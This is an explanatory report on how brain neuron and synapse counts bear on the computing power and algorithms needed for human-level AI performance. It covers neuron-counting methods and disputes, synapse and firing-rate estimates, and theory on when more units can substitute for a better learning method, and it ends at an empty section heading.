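# What the number of neurons in the brain says about the computing power and algorithms needed for human-level performance

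## The question, and how many neurons and connections a human brain has

A human brain contains tens of billions of neurons, the cells that carry and process its signals, and at least a hundred trillion connections between them. Engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers have long used these figures to judge how much computing power a machine would need to perform as well as a person, and how complicated its algorithms would have to be. People have drawn conflicting conclusions about both, sometimes from the same number.

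A neuron receives signals through synapses, the connections where one neuron influences another. When enough input arrives within a short time, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, down a long output fibre. When the spike reaches the synapses on that fibre, it releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of learning.

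Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, imitate this arrangement in a much simpler form. A network consists of units, each of which takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters, and nearly all of them are weights. One multiplication or addition of two numbers counts as one FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second.

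The procedure for training a neural network is short enough to write on a page: run the network on an example, measure the error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This procedure is the learning algorithm. After many repetitions, it may produce billions of parameter values that nobody can read as a set of rules, and those values are the learned solution. Since a short learning algorithm can produce an extremely intricate solution, the intricacy of a solution is weak evidence that the algorithm behind it is intricate.

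*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes the human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections as an intimidating number. If understanding intelligence meant understanding every connection, there would be no hope of a simple account. But genes and decades of experience together produce an adult brain's wiring, so the number of connections sets no lower limit on how complicated the brain's learning algorithm is.

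### Three conclusions people draw

The most direct inference from the neuron count is that matching the brain takes a great deal of computing power. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist whose work produced the best-known count, states the premise in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013): if neurons are the brain's computational units, a brain with more of them should have greater computational abilities. The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing on the website Edge, put the requirement at about 100 trillion calculations per second, and added that it would rise, "maybe a lot", if the programmer insisted on representing each neuron separately.

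A large count can also support a more hopeful conclusion, which this report calls the compensation claim. The claim is that the brain's many neurons and synapses let it use simpler algorithms than a machine with fewer resources would need for the same performance. In many ordinary programming problems, faster hardware likewise makes a simpler algorithm practical. For example, a program can find the shortest route through ten towns by trying all of the roughly 3.6 million orders of visiting them and keeping the best. A fast computer can do this with a few lines of code, but someone with only pencil and paper would need a much more efficient method.

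The neuron count alone does not establish the compensation claim. Having many neurons would allow the brain to use a simple method, but doesn't show that it uses one. The brain may run a complicated method that needs all of its neurons. Or neurons may be poor components, and evolution needed billions of them to get anything done. Nautilus' *Why is the human brain so efficient* puts the maximum rate of the brain's basic operations at about a thousand per second, some ten million times slower than a computer's. On that reading, much of the brain's bulk makes up for slow parts, and a machine with fast parts could work with far fewer.

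Game-playing programs have prompted a different inference, that human thought must be at least as complicated as the software that competes with it. The chess programs of the 1990s examined enormous numbers of continuations and scored the resulting positions with elaborate formulas, and the best human players could still compete with them. A.J. Hoane, who worked on IBM's chess machine, said that players like Garry Kasparov "are doing some mysterious computation we can't figure out", according to the newsletter Science Frontiers. The inference assumes that a person and a machine need equally complicated methods to play equally well. If the compensation claim is right, that assumption is wrong, because some of a program's complexity makes up for the limits of its hardware.

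The argument for a large computing requirement and the compensation claim both start from the same neuron count, but the first is a reason to think human-level performance is harder to reach and the second is a reason to think it is easier. If the brain does use enormous resources, a programmer with a 1970s computer has far too little computing power and could make up the difference only with a much cleverer method than the brain's. A programmer with a large data centre may already have enough computing power and only need to find an algorithm, which could turn out to be fairly simple. A high estimate of the brain's resources therefore means that adequate hardware arrives later, but it also gives some reason to expect easier progress once the hardware exists. Which effect matters more depends on whether computing power or ideas are scarcer, which can't be determined from the neuron count.

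### Counting the neurons

Estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, before the literature settled on 100 billion around 1991 for no clear reason (Goriely, 2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*). When Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists about the figure in 2007, most thought the matter was closed, but none could cite an original source (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*).

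Counting the neurons in a whole brain was difficult in practice. The established technique, stereology, counts cells in small sampled volumes of thin tissue slices and scales the count up to the whole structure. It works well where cells are spread fairly evenly, but their density varies so much across a whole brain that the sampling becomes very laborious, and researchers had mostly applied it to single regions.

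Herculano-Houzel and Lent dealt with the uneven density by developing the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns brain tissue into a soup in which the cell nuclei are evenly spread, so that a few drops represent the whole. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, applied it to the brains of four Brazilian men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 who had died without neurological disease or cognitive impairment. They fixed each brain with a preservative, cut it into cerebral cortex, cerebellum and the rest, and ground the pieces in a detergent solution that breaks cells apart but leaves their nuclei whole. Almost every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so they could count cells by counting nuclei. They stained the DNA with a fluorescent dye, shook the suspension until it was uniform, counted the nuclei in a small known volume under a microscope,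 and scaled that count up to the total volume of liquid.

That gives all cells, neurons or not. To pick out the neurons the team added an antibody to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons and in no glia (the brain's supporting cells). They checked at least 500 nuclei per sample, took the share that lit up, and applied that share to the total. One brain took four to six weeks. The average came to 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, and almost as many other cells. The neurons were distributed very unevenly:

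| Part of the brain | Share of brain mass | Neurons (billions) | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 82% | 16.3 | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 | 80% |
| Everything else | 8% | 0.7 | under 1% |

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain long associated with the control of movement, has such a large share of the brain's neurons because its cells are very small and densely packed. Any estimate of thinking power from neuron counts therefore depends on which neurons are included. If the cortex does most of the processing for language and planning, an estimate for those abilities should start from its 16 billion neurons, about a fifth of the brain's total.

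The method misses neurons that lack NeuN, among them the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum and certain cells in the brainstem. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that the brainstem part of this error is at most roughly 5% of the brain's cells, because all the tissue outside the cortex and cerebellum, which includes the brainstem, holds only about 8 billion cells. The team also left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had cut it at inconsistent levels. Neither gap looks large enough to matter much here.

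### The dispute over 86 billion

Goriely objects to what people have concluded from four brains, not to the counting method. The average of a small sample can differ considerably from the population average by chance. The standard margin of error is the sample's standard deviation (8.1 billion) divided by the square root of the sample size (giving about 4.1 billion), then multiplied by a factor that grows as samples shrink (3.18 for four brains). That gives a margin of 13 billion either way. If neuron counts follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the male average is 73 to 99 billion, so the decimal place in "86.1 billion" means very little.

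Goriely then compares this with the only other whole-brain study he could find, from Lent's group in 2013, which used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The highest count among the women, 72 billion, was below the lowest he reconstructs for the four men, 79 billion.

Neither brain weight nor age fully explains the difference between the men's and women's neuron counts. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams to the women's 1,291, but scaling up the women's count in proportion brings it only to 78.6 billion. Among the women, neuron number did not rise consistently with brain weight. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Goriely knows of no evidence that men and women with brains of equal weight differ systematically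 in neuron number. The women were older, but normal ageing seems to remove few neurons from the cortex. He suspects that differences in dissection or tissue handling between experiments may have caused unidentified errors.

The interval looks, if anything, too narrow. Azevedo and colleagues report in the original paper that they kept the 71-year-old's brain in the sample because its cell count resembled those of the other three. Choosing a data point for its similarity shrinks the spread, which determines the margin.

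Lent, a senior author on the 2009 paper, replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defended the figure and answered the complaint about sample size by pointing to the difficulty of studying post-mortem human brains. He also stressed the need for markers that are specific to neurons and common to all of them, and recommended using the numbers with caution. Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, replied as well. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he granted that no single number fits everyone, since sex, age, brain mass and life history all affect the count, but held that approximate figures are still worth having.

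Goriely seems right on the statistics. The scarcity of suitable brains explains the small sample but doesn't narrow the interval. Independent evidence does suggest that the soup method is not far off. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*, by researchers who use the rival slice-based technique, finds the 2009 figures for regions outside the cerebellum within the normal range. It accepts the soup method for totals, provided that the stain identifies cells correctly. For the cortex alone, the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Individuals within each study differed by 100% or more.

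For comparing brains with computers, it is sensible to assume that a human brain has between 60 and 100 billion neurons. The top of that range is about 1.7 times the bottom. That difference would matter a lot in a study of disease, but it is small compared with other uncertainties in any estimate of the brain's computing power, several of which are factors of ten or more.

### Synapses and firing rates

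The number of synapses is one of those larger uncertainties. Popular accounts tend to give a single round number. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025), for example, gives "roughly 100 trillion". Researchers have counted all 50 million connections in the fruit fly brain, but nobody has done this for a human brain, so human totals are estimated from samples.

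The abstract of *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) describes how researchers estimated the number of synapses in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex. They divided each hemisphere into four regions and estimated the volume of each by laying a grid of points over slices and counting the points that landed on cortex. To find the density, they stained the tissue to make synapses visible and counted them in tiny sampled volumes with an electron microscope. Density times volume gives the total number of synapses. The standard result from work of this kind is about 1.5 × 10^14, or 150 trillion, as listed in *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database. That corresponds to about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each.

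Other inputs give a higher estimate. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, a computer simulation, assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre. The grey matter of the cortex, where most of its synapses lie, made up 42% of the four brains that Azevedo and colleagues weighed, or roughly 600 cubic centimetres. Multiplying the two gives about 4 × 10^14 synapses, more than double the standard figure. The four brains were relatively heavy, but that explains only part of the difference.

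The upper end of the often repeated range for the whole brain, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, has weaker support. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that one source for the range gives no citation. It also doubts a figure of 7 × 10^14, which comes from assigning 7,000 synapses to each of 100 billion neurons. That doubt is well founded, because 7,000 is an average for the neocortex, and most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only about four inputs each. A few hundred trillion is probably a safer figure than a quadrillion, though it could still be off by a factor of several.

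How often the synapses are active matters even more. A neuron cannot fire much more than a thousand times a second, and hardly any sustain that rate. Recordings from busy neurons often show tens of spikes a second, but the average across the cortex is much lower. The cortex has only enough energy for around one spike per neuron per second, give or take several-fold. With 1.5 × 10^14 synapses, that rate means about 1.5 × 10^14 synaptic events a second. The maximum rate would give a thousand times as many, so estimates of the computing required are far larger if they assume the maximum rate instead of the typical one.

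### What to compare with what

No fixed number of artificial network units is equivalent to one neuron, though it is natural to match the two because the units descend from an early model of the neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a cell that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) calls their picture greatly oversimplified, and later biology supports this. A neuron's inputs arrive on branching fibres called dendrites, and a branch can combine its own inputs in complicated ways before anything reaches the cell body. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta even describes dendrites as miniature neural networks, in a passage reproduced in Philosophy Ideas' *Single Idea 24485*. The timing of spikes can matter too, and chemicals that spread through whole brain regions change how neurons respond. A standard artificial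 unit has none of these features, but it can work with more precise numbers than noisy living cells can, and it delivers its output in far less than a millisecond.

Synapses and parameters are a better match, although still a loose one. Learning changes both, and both account for most of the computation, since every signal that passes along a connection has to be weighted by that connection's strength. Synapses also far outnumber neurons, as parameters do units. The choice of comparison changes the answer a great deal. A network with 100 billion parameters has about as many parameters as a brain has neurons, but the brain's 150 trillion synapses outnumber those parameters by about 1,500 to 1.

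An artificial network can need fewer parameters than a brain needs synapses for the same task, because it can reuse them. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small set of parameters at every position in a picture, so one parameter serves as the weight for thousands of connections. A brain has no known way of sharing a synapse between distant places. If it needs the same edge detector in a thousand parts of the visual field, it has to grow or learn a thousand copies. Some of its hundred trillion synapses must therefore be duplicates, but nobody knows how many.

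## Theory: when more units can stand in for a better method

Duplicate edge detectors are wasteful, but they can all work at once, and because neurons are slow, the brain has little alternative.

### The hundred-step argument

In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the slowness of neurons limits what kind of program a brain could be running. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) gives the argument. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If each response takes five milliseconds, half a second allows a hundred in sequence. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and handled a much narrower range of cases.

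Most of the work must therefore happen in parallel within each step. The previous section's estimate of 1.5 × 10^14 synaptic events a second gives about 75 trillion events in half a second, or 750 billion per step. A computer doing a million operations a second, one at a time, would need more than two years to process all 75 trillion, even if each event took only one operation.

The same timing limits how much information one neuron can pass to another. Within a few milliseconds a neuron can send only a few bits, because its range of firing rates is narrow and, in Feldman and colleagues' view, the system is too noisy for finely timed codes. Neurons therefore can't pass each other a long description of an object, as subroutines in a conventional program can, so most of the brain's knowledge has to be in its pattern of connections.

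Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Their network for it has 26 units and 138 links. Units for compatible features strengthen each other and units for rival features suppress each other, until the network settles into one consistent interpretation of the whole cube. Each unit does little more than add up its inputs, and the network works much the same if the exact rule changes. The individual steps could be this simple because the researchers chose the specific links themselves, building their knowledge of how cubes look into the wiring.

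That is a reason not to read too much into the hundred-step limit. It restricts the length of the brain's program but not its complexity, and a hundred steps with hundreds of billions of different operations in each could be far more intricate than any software. The limit also applies only to quick responses. At five milliseconds a step, a chess player who thinks for three minutes has time for 36,000 steps. Even the figure of a hundred is rough because, as Liqun Luo points out in Nautilus, some events inside dendrites are faster than the exchange of spikes.

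Luo also describes how averaging across many neurons makes up for noise. A single neuron's firing might represent a quantity to within about 1%. If 100 neurons carry the same quantity and their errors are independent, a neuron that averages them gets it to within about 0.1%, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. Matching the precision of a 32-bit number, about one part in four billion, would take nearly 2 × 10^15 neurons, or some 20,000 human brains. Neurons used for averaging give the brain no advantage in method over a computer, which already has precise numbers.

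### Storing answers instead of computing them

The most direct way to replace method with size is to store the answers in advance. Someone who has memorised the multiplication table can give the product of seven and eight without knowing how to multiply. However hard the answers were to work out, using the table only requires finding the right entry and reading it.

But tables quickly become impossibly large. A question that depends on n yes-or-no inputs has 2^n possible cases, so each additional input doubles the size of the table. If each of 150 trillion synapses stored one answer, they could hold a table for only about 47 inputs. A black-and-white picture seven dots wide and seven dots high already has 49 inputs, and each human eye sends signals to the brain through about a million cells.

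Much less ambitious schemes also need too many units. Feldman and colleagues consider a visual system with a separate unit for every line that could join two points on the retina. A million points make about 500 billion pairs, several times the brain's 86 billion neurons. They rule out any method of seeing that needs a number of units proportional to the square of the number of inputs, and conclude that researchers have to find cleverer codes. So even a brain with that many neurons needs methods that use fewer units.

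A complete table for chess is far out of reach because there are too many legal positions. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, the computer scientist John Tromp describes estimating the total by drawing candidate positions at random. He and his collaborators checked whether each could arise in a real game, either by constructing a game that leads to it or by proving that none exists. In the discussion thread *On the number of chess positions*, he reports that 56,011 of the first million were legal, which gives an estimated total of 4.79 × 10^44, give or take 1%.

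Suppose a brain had 10^15 synapses, the top of the popular range, and each could store a whole chess position together with its best move. The table would still cover only one legal position in about 5 × 10^29. Many of these positions are bizarre, with several extra queens or knights from promoted pawns. Leaving out every position that involves promotion reduces the total to less than 4 × 10^37, a limit proved by Daniel Gourion. If the true number is anywhere near that limit, the brain would still have too few synapses by a factor of about 10^22.

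Chess masters remember many patterns, but they can't be playing from a complete table of positions. Stored answers help them because similar positions often call for similar moves, so one remembered case can serve for many new ones. Some questions lack this regularity, such as whether an odd number of lights is on in a row of fifty. Switching any one light changes the answer, so remembering the answer for one arrangement doesn't help with the arrangements closest to it, and a table would need an entry for every arrangement. Counting the lights is easy, but it requires a method rather than stored answers.

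### Spreading inputs over more units

A unit that learns can handle cases it has never stored. The simplest kind outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and "no" otherwise, and training adjusts its weights a little after each mistake. If some set of weights gives the right output on every example, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps, but often no such weights exist.

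For example, suppose the unit has two switches as inputs and should output "yes" when exactly one is on. With both switches off, the total is zero and the output should be "no", so the threshold can't be below zero. Each switch alone must push the total past the threshold. But then both switches together push it further still, so the unit outputs "yes" when it should output "no", and no amount of training can make it right in all four cases.

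An extra unit solves the problem. It comes on only when both switches are on, and its output serves as a third input with a weight of −2. With weights of 1 for the switches and a threshold of one half, the total is 1 when one switch is on and 0 when both or neither are, so every answer is right. The extra unit combines the original inputs in a way that a weighted sum could not, and it didn't have to learn anything to do so.

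Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how much such extra inputs help in general. There are 2^p ways to label each of p patterns "yes" or "no", and Cover asked how many of them a unit with N adjustable weights, including the threshold, can reproduce.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the answer by adding one pattern at a time. Picture each pattern as a point in space and the unit as a flat boundary between the "yes" points and the "no" points. For some labellings of the old points, a boundary that separates them can also pass exactly through the new point. A tiny tilt then puts the new point on either side, so these labellings each produce two. All the others produce only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight's worth of freedom, so the number of labellings that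 double equals the count for a unit with N − 1 weights:

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Repeating this step down to a single point gives the full formula, in which B(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things out of n:

C(p, N) = 2 × [B(p − 1, 0) + B(p − 1, 1) + … + B(p − 1, N − 1)]

The two switches make four patterns, which allow 16 labellings. A unit with two input weights and a threshold has N = 3, so it can reproduce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of them. It cannot reproduce "exactly one switch is on" or its opposite. The third input raises N to 4, and the formula gives all 16.

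For larger numbers it helps to know that the share of labellings a unit can learn equals the chance of getting fewer than N heads in p − 1 tosses of a coin. When p is 2N, that chance is exactly one half. With many weights the outcome of so many tosses is very predictable, so the share drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none around that point. This is why Cover gives a unit's capacity as two random patterns per weight. The table applies the formula to a unit with 100 inputs, and to the same unit after an intermediate layer has expanded the 100 inputs into 1,000. (Here the threshold stays at zero, so the weights are the inputs' alone.)

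| Random patterns to learn | Labellings within reach, 100 inputs | Labellings within reach, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | all |
| 150 | over 99.99% | all |
| 200 | 50% | all |
| 250 | under 0.1% | all |
| 1,000 | practically none | all |
| 2,000 | practically none | 50% |

The original unit thus has practically no chance of learning a set of 1,000 random patterns, while the expanded unit can certainly learn it with the same training procedure. The new inputs have to combine the original ones nonlinearly, for example by multiplying two of them. Ten copies of each original input would also make 1,000 inputs, but they wouldn't help, because any weighted sum of the copies equals some weighted sum of the originals. A hundred on-off inputs form 4,950 pairs, and a unit that receives the product of each pair along with the original inputs can learn roughly 10,000 random patterns instead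 of 200.

The extra capacity also increases the number of training examples needed, as Cover worked out in the same report. After training, many different boundaries may fit all the examples, and a new pattern is ambiguous if some of those boundaries would label it "yes" and others "no". With random labels, nearly every new pattern is ambiguous until the unit has seen about two examples per weight. By Cover's formula, reducing the ambiguous share to a tenth takes about 11 examples per weight, or 1,100 for the small unit and 11,000 for the expanded one. A learner that expands its inputs instead of using a better method may therefore need more experience.

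Random labels are the worst case, as Cover acknowledges. In ordinary life the members of a category tend to resemble each other, and a boundary midway between two clusters will usually classify new members of either correctly. How many examples an expanded circuit needs depends on how orderly its task is, which the formula does not account for.

### The cerebellum and the fly's smell circuit

Most of the neurons in a human brain are granule cells in the cerebellum, which seem to form an expansion layer. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 independently proposed theories of the cerebellum based on this idea. Mossy fibres carry signals about the body and its surroundings to the granule cells, each of which combines a few of these signals. The granule cells send their output to the Purkinje cells, which are much larger and much rarer and serve as the trainable units. A separate fibre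 reaches each Purkinje cell and, in these theories, delivers the teaching signal that changes its synapses.

If the theory is right, most of the cerebellum's neurons are there so that a simple learning rule can succeed at the next stage. That would be the best biological example of more units making up for a simpler method. But its relevance would be limited, because the claim is mainly about human-level thought, and people who live without a cerebellum can still think and speak.

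Insects have a similar arrangement. In the fruit fly, odour signals spread out over a large population of Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, where the fly learns which smells go with food or danger. *Frozen algorithms* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021), a review of how wiring affects learning, describes a 2017 model of such circuits by Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues. They calculated how many inputs each cell in the middle layer should receive to make the layer's responses as varied as possible. If every cell received nearly all the inputs, the cells would respond too much alike for the expansion to help. The best numbers matched the sparse wiring that anatomists find in both the cerebellum and the fly.

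A match in two such distant animals is fairly good evidence that these circuits serve to separate patterns. But the prediction depends on the connections into the middle layer staying fixed while only its output connections change with learning. When the modellers let a teaching signal adjust the input connections as well, the predicted sparseness no longer followed, and denser wiring seemed to allow faster learning.

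### Redundant connections that make learning easier

In all these examples the small circuit could not do the task at all. Extra neurons can also help when a smaller network could already do the task perfectly. Raman and O'Leary (2018), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, showed this by training simulated "student" networks to give the same outputs as a "teacher" network with random, fixed connections. The students had different numbers of neurons in their inner layers, but each could in principle copy the teacher exactly.

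The student networks learned by the usual error-reducing procedure, but the researchers added random noise to each weight change to imitate a biological learning rule that gets the direction only partly right. They compared networks of three sizes, with 12 runs of each. The larger networks improved faster and made smaller errors after 1,000 training cycles. In the published version, Raman, Rotondo and O'Leary (2019) describe this as faster and more precise learning through additional connectivity.

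The explanation is that the extra connections dilute the mistakes. Every learning step moves the weights partly in the useful direction and partly in useless ones. For a useless step of length s, the average damage is

½ × s² × K / N

where N is the number of synapses and K is the total curvature of the error, meaning how sharply the error bends upward, added up over all N directions in which the weights can move. In a network with redundant connections, many combined changes cancel out and leave the output almost as it was. A misdirected step of the same length then does less harm on average. This works as long as the added connections don't increase K faster than they increase the effect of useful changes.

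The benefit of extra neurons depends on how far the network exceeds the needs of the task. *Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy* supports this with a model of movement control in which learning speeds up as the gap widens between the number of neurons and the number of conditions the task imposes, not because of the number of neurons as such. A large brain can therefore use its synapses to learn simple things quickly or to do complicated things at all, but the same synapses can't provide both benefits in full. So we can't tell from a total for the whole brain how much redundancy is left for any one skill.

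### Learning rules that get worse with size

Redundancy makes up for an inaccurate learning rule, but some simple rules become less accurate as the network grows. The crudest is trial and error, which changes all the synapses at random, keeps the change if performance improves, and reverses it if performance gets worse. A brain could easily do this, since every synapse needs only the same signal that performance is getting better or worse. Raman and O'Leary's review shows why it scales badly. With more synapses there are more directions in which to go wrong, and the average match between the random change and the best direction falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of synapses. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their formula gives about 0.08 for 100 synapses and 0.0008 for a million.

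Better feedback reduces the problem. Raman and O'Leary compare a tennis coach who gives each serve a mark out of ten with a player who works out which parts of the serve earn good marks. If a circuit has four separate outputs, and each quarter of its synapses receives feedback about its own output, the trial-and-error rule has only a quarter as many synapses to sort out at once. The fly's mushroom body seems to be organised this way. Anatomists divide it into 15 compartments, each with its own types of dopamine cells, and different sets of these cells are necessary for learning about different rewards, even when the resulting behaviour is the same.

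This evidence counts against the simplest version of the compensation claim. If trial and error were enough, a brain would need only one broadcast signal and a great many synapses. The fly has instead evolved specialised feedback wiring, which Raman and O'Leary say takes a lot of resources to grow. Redundancy can still make up for a learning rule that is crude in other ways, if the rule's accuracy stays constant as the network grows or falls more slowly than that of trial and error. They add that this may happen only in extremely large networks. A rule that performs poorly in a small simulation might therefore do well in a brain, though so far this is only a prediction.

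Noise inside the synapses sets another limit. The molecules that determine a synapse's strength are constantly being replaced, so its strength drifts even when the animal is learning nothing. Each added synapse drifts independently, so the total noise grows with the network and dilution can't remove it. When the 2018 simulations included a small amount of this noise, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse. In Raman and O'Leary's analysis, the best network size grows without limit as synaptic noise approaches zero, and it is smaller when the learning rule is better because there is less error to dilute.

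They suggest that this may limit the size of brains, and may help explain why some disorders combine learning difficulties with unusually dense connections. Both ideas are speculative. The optimum applies to one circuit learning one task, and a brain could grow by adding circuits while keeping each at a suitable size. Nobody has measured whether circuits in the human brain are above or below their optimum. Artificial networks have no unavoidable drift in their weights, so this limit doesn't apply to them. The very large networks described in a later section could therefore keep improving with size where a living circuit would not.

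### Problems that need many steps in sequence

Some problems need steps in sequence, and extra width is an extremely poor substitute for those steps. One example is repeatedly folding a strip of paper, marked from 0 to 1, in half and stretching it back to its original length. A graph of where each point ends up has one peak after one fold, two peaks after two folds, and a zigzag of 2^k straight pieces after k folds. A layer of two simple artificial units can perform one fold, so 50 layers with 100 units in total can perform 50 folds.

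Now suppose a network must produce the same zigzag in a single layer. Each unit's graph has one bend, and adding the graphs together can't create bends anywhere else, so the layer needs a unit for every bend. After 50 folds there are 2^50 − 1 bends, or about 10^15. The layer would therefore need more than ten thousand times as many units as a human brain has neurons, while 100 units can produce the same zigzag in 50 steps.

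The brain faces a less extreme form of this limit because it has many stages. It can fit about a hundred steps into half a second and can use the same neurons again if it has longer. But the example shows that more units can't always make up for too few steps. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally is hard for a similar reason. The method is short and taught in primary school, but it requires a long chain of exact intermediate results, which a pocket calculator handles better than a brain with 86 billion neurons.

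### Where a simple method could be enough

The claim that more units can make up for a weaker method is most plausible for tasks in which similar situations call for similar responses, a few dozen steps are enough, and experience provides plenty of examples with informative feedback. Recognising faces, understanding familiar words and controlling movement all fit this description. A brain could plausibly learn such tasks with a fairly simple learning rule and a very large number of adjustable connections, although what those connections came to store would be complex.

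The claim is much weaker for tasks where one small change can reverse the answer, or where each result depends on a long series of earlier ones, such as exact arithmetic or proving that a chess position is a forced win. Many activities combine both kinds of task. A chess player may see at a glance that an attack looks promising, then need several minutes to check whether it works. Large numbers of neurons could make that first judgment possible with a simple method, but they do much less to shorten the checking.

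The anatomy of the human cerebellum fits a specific theory of how large numbers of neurons make learning simple. The cerebral cortex, which matters more for language and planning, has no equally well-supported theory of this kind, so the argument that more neurons substitute for a better method there has to rest on other evidence.

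## Comparisons between species, between people, and after brain injury

If more neurons make a brain more capable, animals with more neurons should manage harder tasks, at least when their brains are similar in design. The mammal counts in this table come from the soup method described earlier, except where marked. The raven and honeybee figures are commonly cited estimates.

| Animal | Whole brain (billions of neurons) | Cerebral cortex (billions of neurons) |
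|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | about 30 (inferred) | 6 to 7 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 57.5 | 3.2 (12.8 by slice counting) |
| Raven | about 2 | about 1.2, in the equivalent region |
| Honeybee | about 0.001 | has no cortex |

The elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), and the whale and chimpanzee cortex figures come from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The chimpanzee total is an estimate based on its cortex figure, since most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex.

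The total number of neurons in a brain is a poor guide to ability. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 251 billion of its 257 billion are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has a third as many neurons as a human cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that human cognitive superiority correlates with the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain.

That is narrower than their earlier hypothesis, described in the same paper, which added cortical and cerebellar neurons together. By that measure, the elephant has 256 billion neurons and humans have 85 billion. They suggest that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. This is plausible, because the elephant has 45 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, far above the usual four. But they proposed this explanation after counting the neurons, so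 the elephant supports the cortical hypothesis less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

### The scaled-up primate brain

In *Lessons from Making Brain Soup* (Scientific American), Herculano-Houzel argues more broadly that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only larger, with more cortical neurons than any other brain on Earth. She considers this the simplest explanation for human cognitive abilities.

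The argument depends on how tightly neurons are packed. In most groups of mammals, a cortex with more neurons also has larger neurons, so its mass grows much faster than its neuron count. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues express this as a power law, in which cortical mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 1.58 in non-primates and 1.09 in primates. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes the cortex about 38 times heavier in other mammals but about 12 times heavier in primates. This is how a baboon's cortex can have ten times as many neurons as an antelope's cortex of similar size.

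According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, the expected volumes of grey and white matter, and the usual primate ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons. The fit is looser when researchers predict the number of cortical neurons from brain mass. The primate rule that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use predicts 24.5 billion for humans, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion that Azevedo and colleagues counted. The rule is accurate for baboons (3.0 billion predicted, 2.9 billion counted) but gives a moderately high estimate for chimpanzees, so it may become less reliable as brains get larger.

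Anatomists also disagree about whether all parts of the human cortex grew in proportion. Herculano-Houzel's group compared eight primate species and found that the prefrontal region, which is important for planning, has about 8% of cortical neurons in humans, the same share as in the other species. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites much older measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the region makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. These figures can't be compared directly with the group's, because they measure how much of the cortex the region occupies rather than its share of neurons. But the group's results suggest that evolution enlarged an existing design, while Brodmann's suggest that it also changed the proportions.

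If evolution mostly enlarged an existing design, that would support the compensation claim. A learning algorithm that works in a monkey might also work in a person, with the additional abilities coming from the additional neurons. The cell counts are consistent with an enlarged design but can't establish it, because a change in the brain's wiring or learning rules could matter a great deal without affecting the number of cells, just as two computers with the same number of transistors can run different programs.

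### The disputed whale counts

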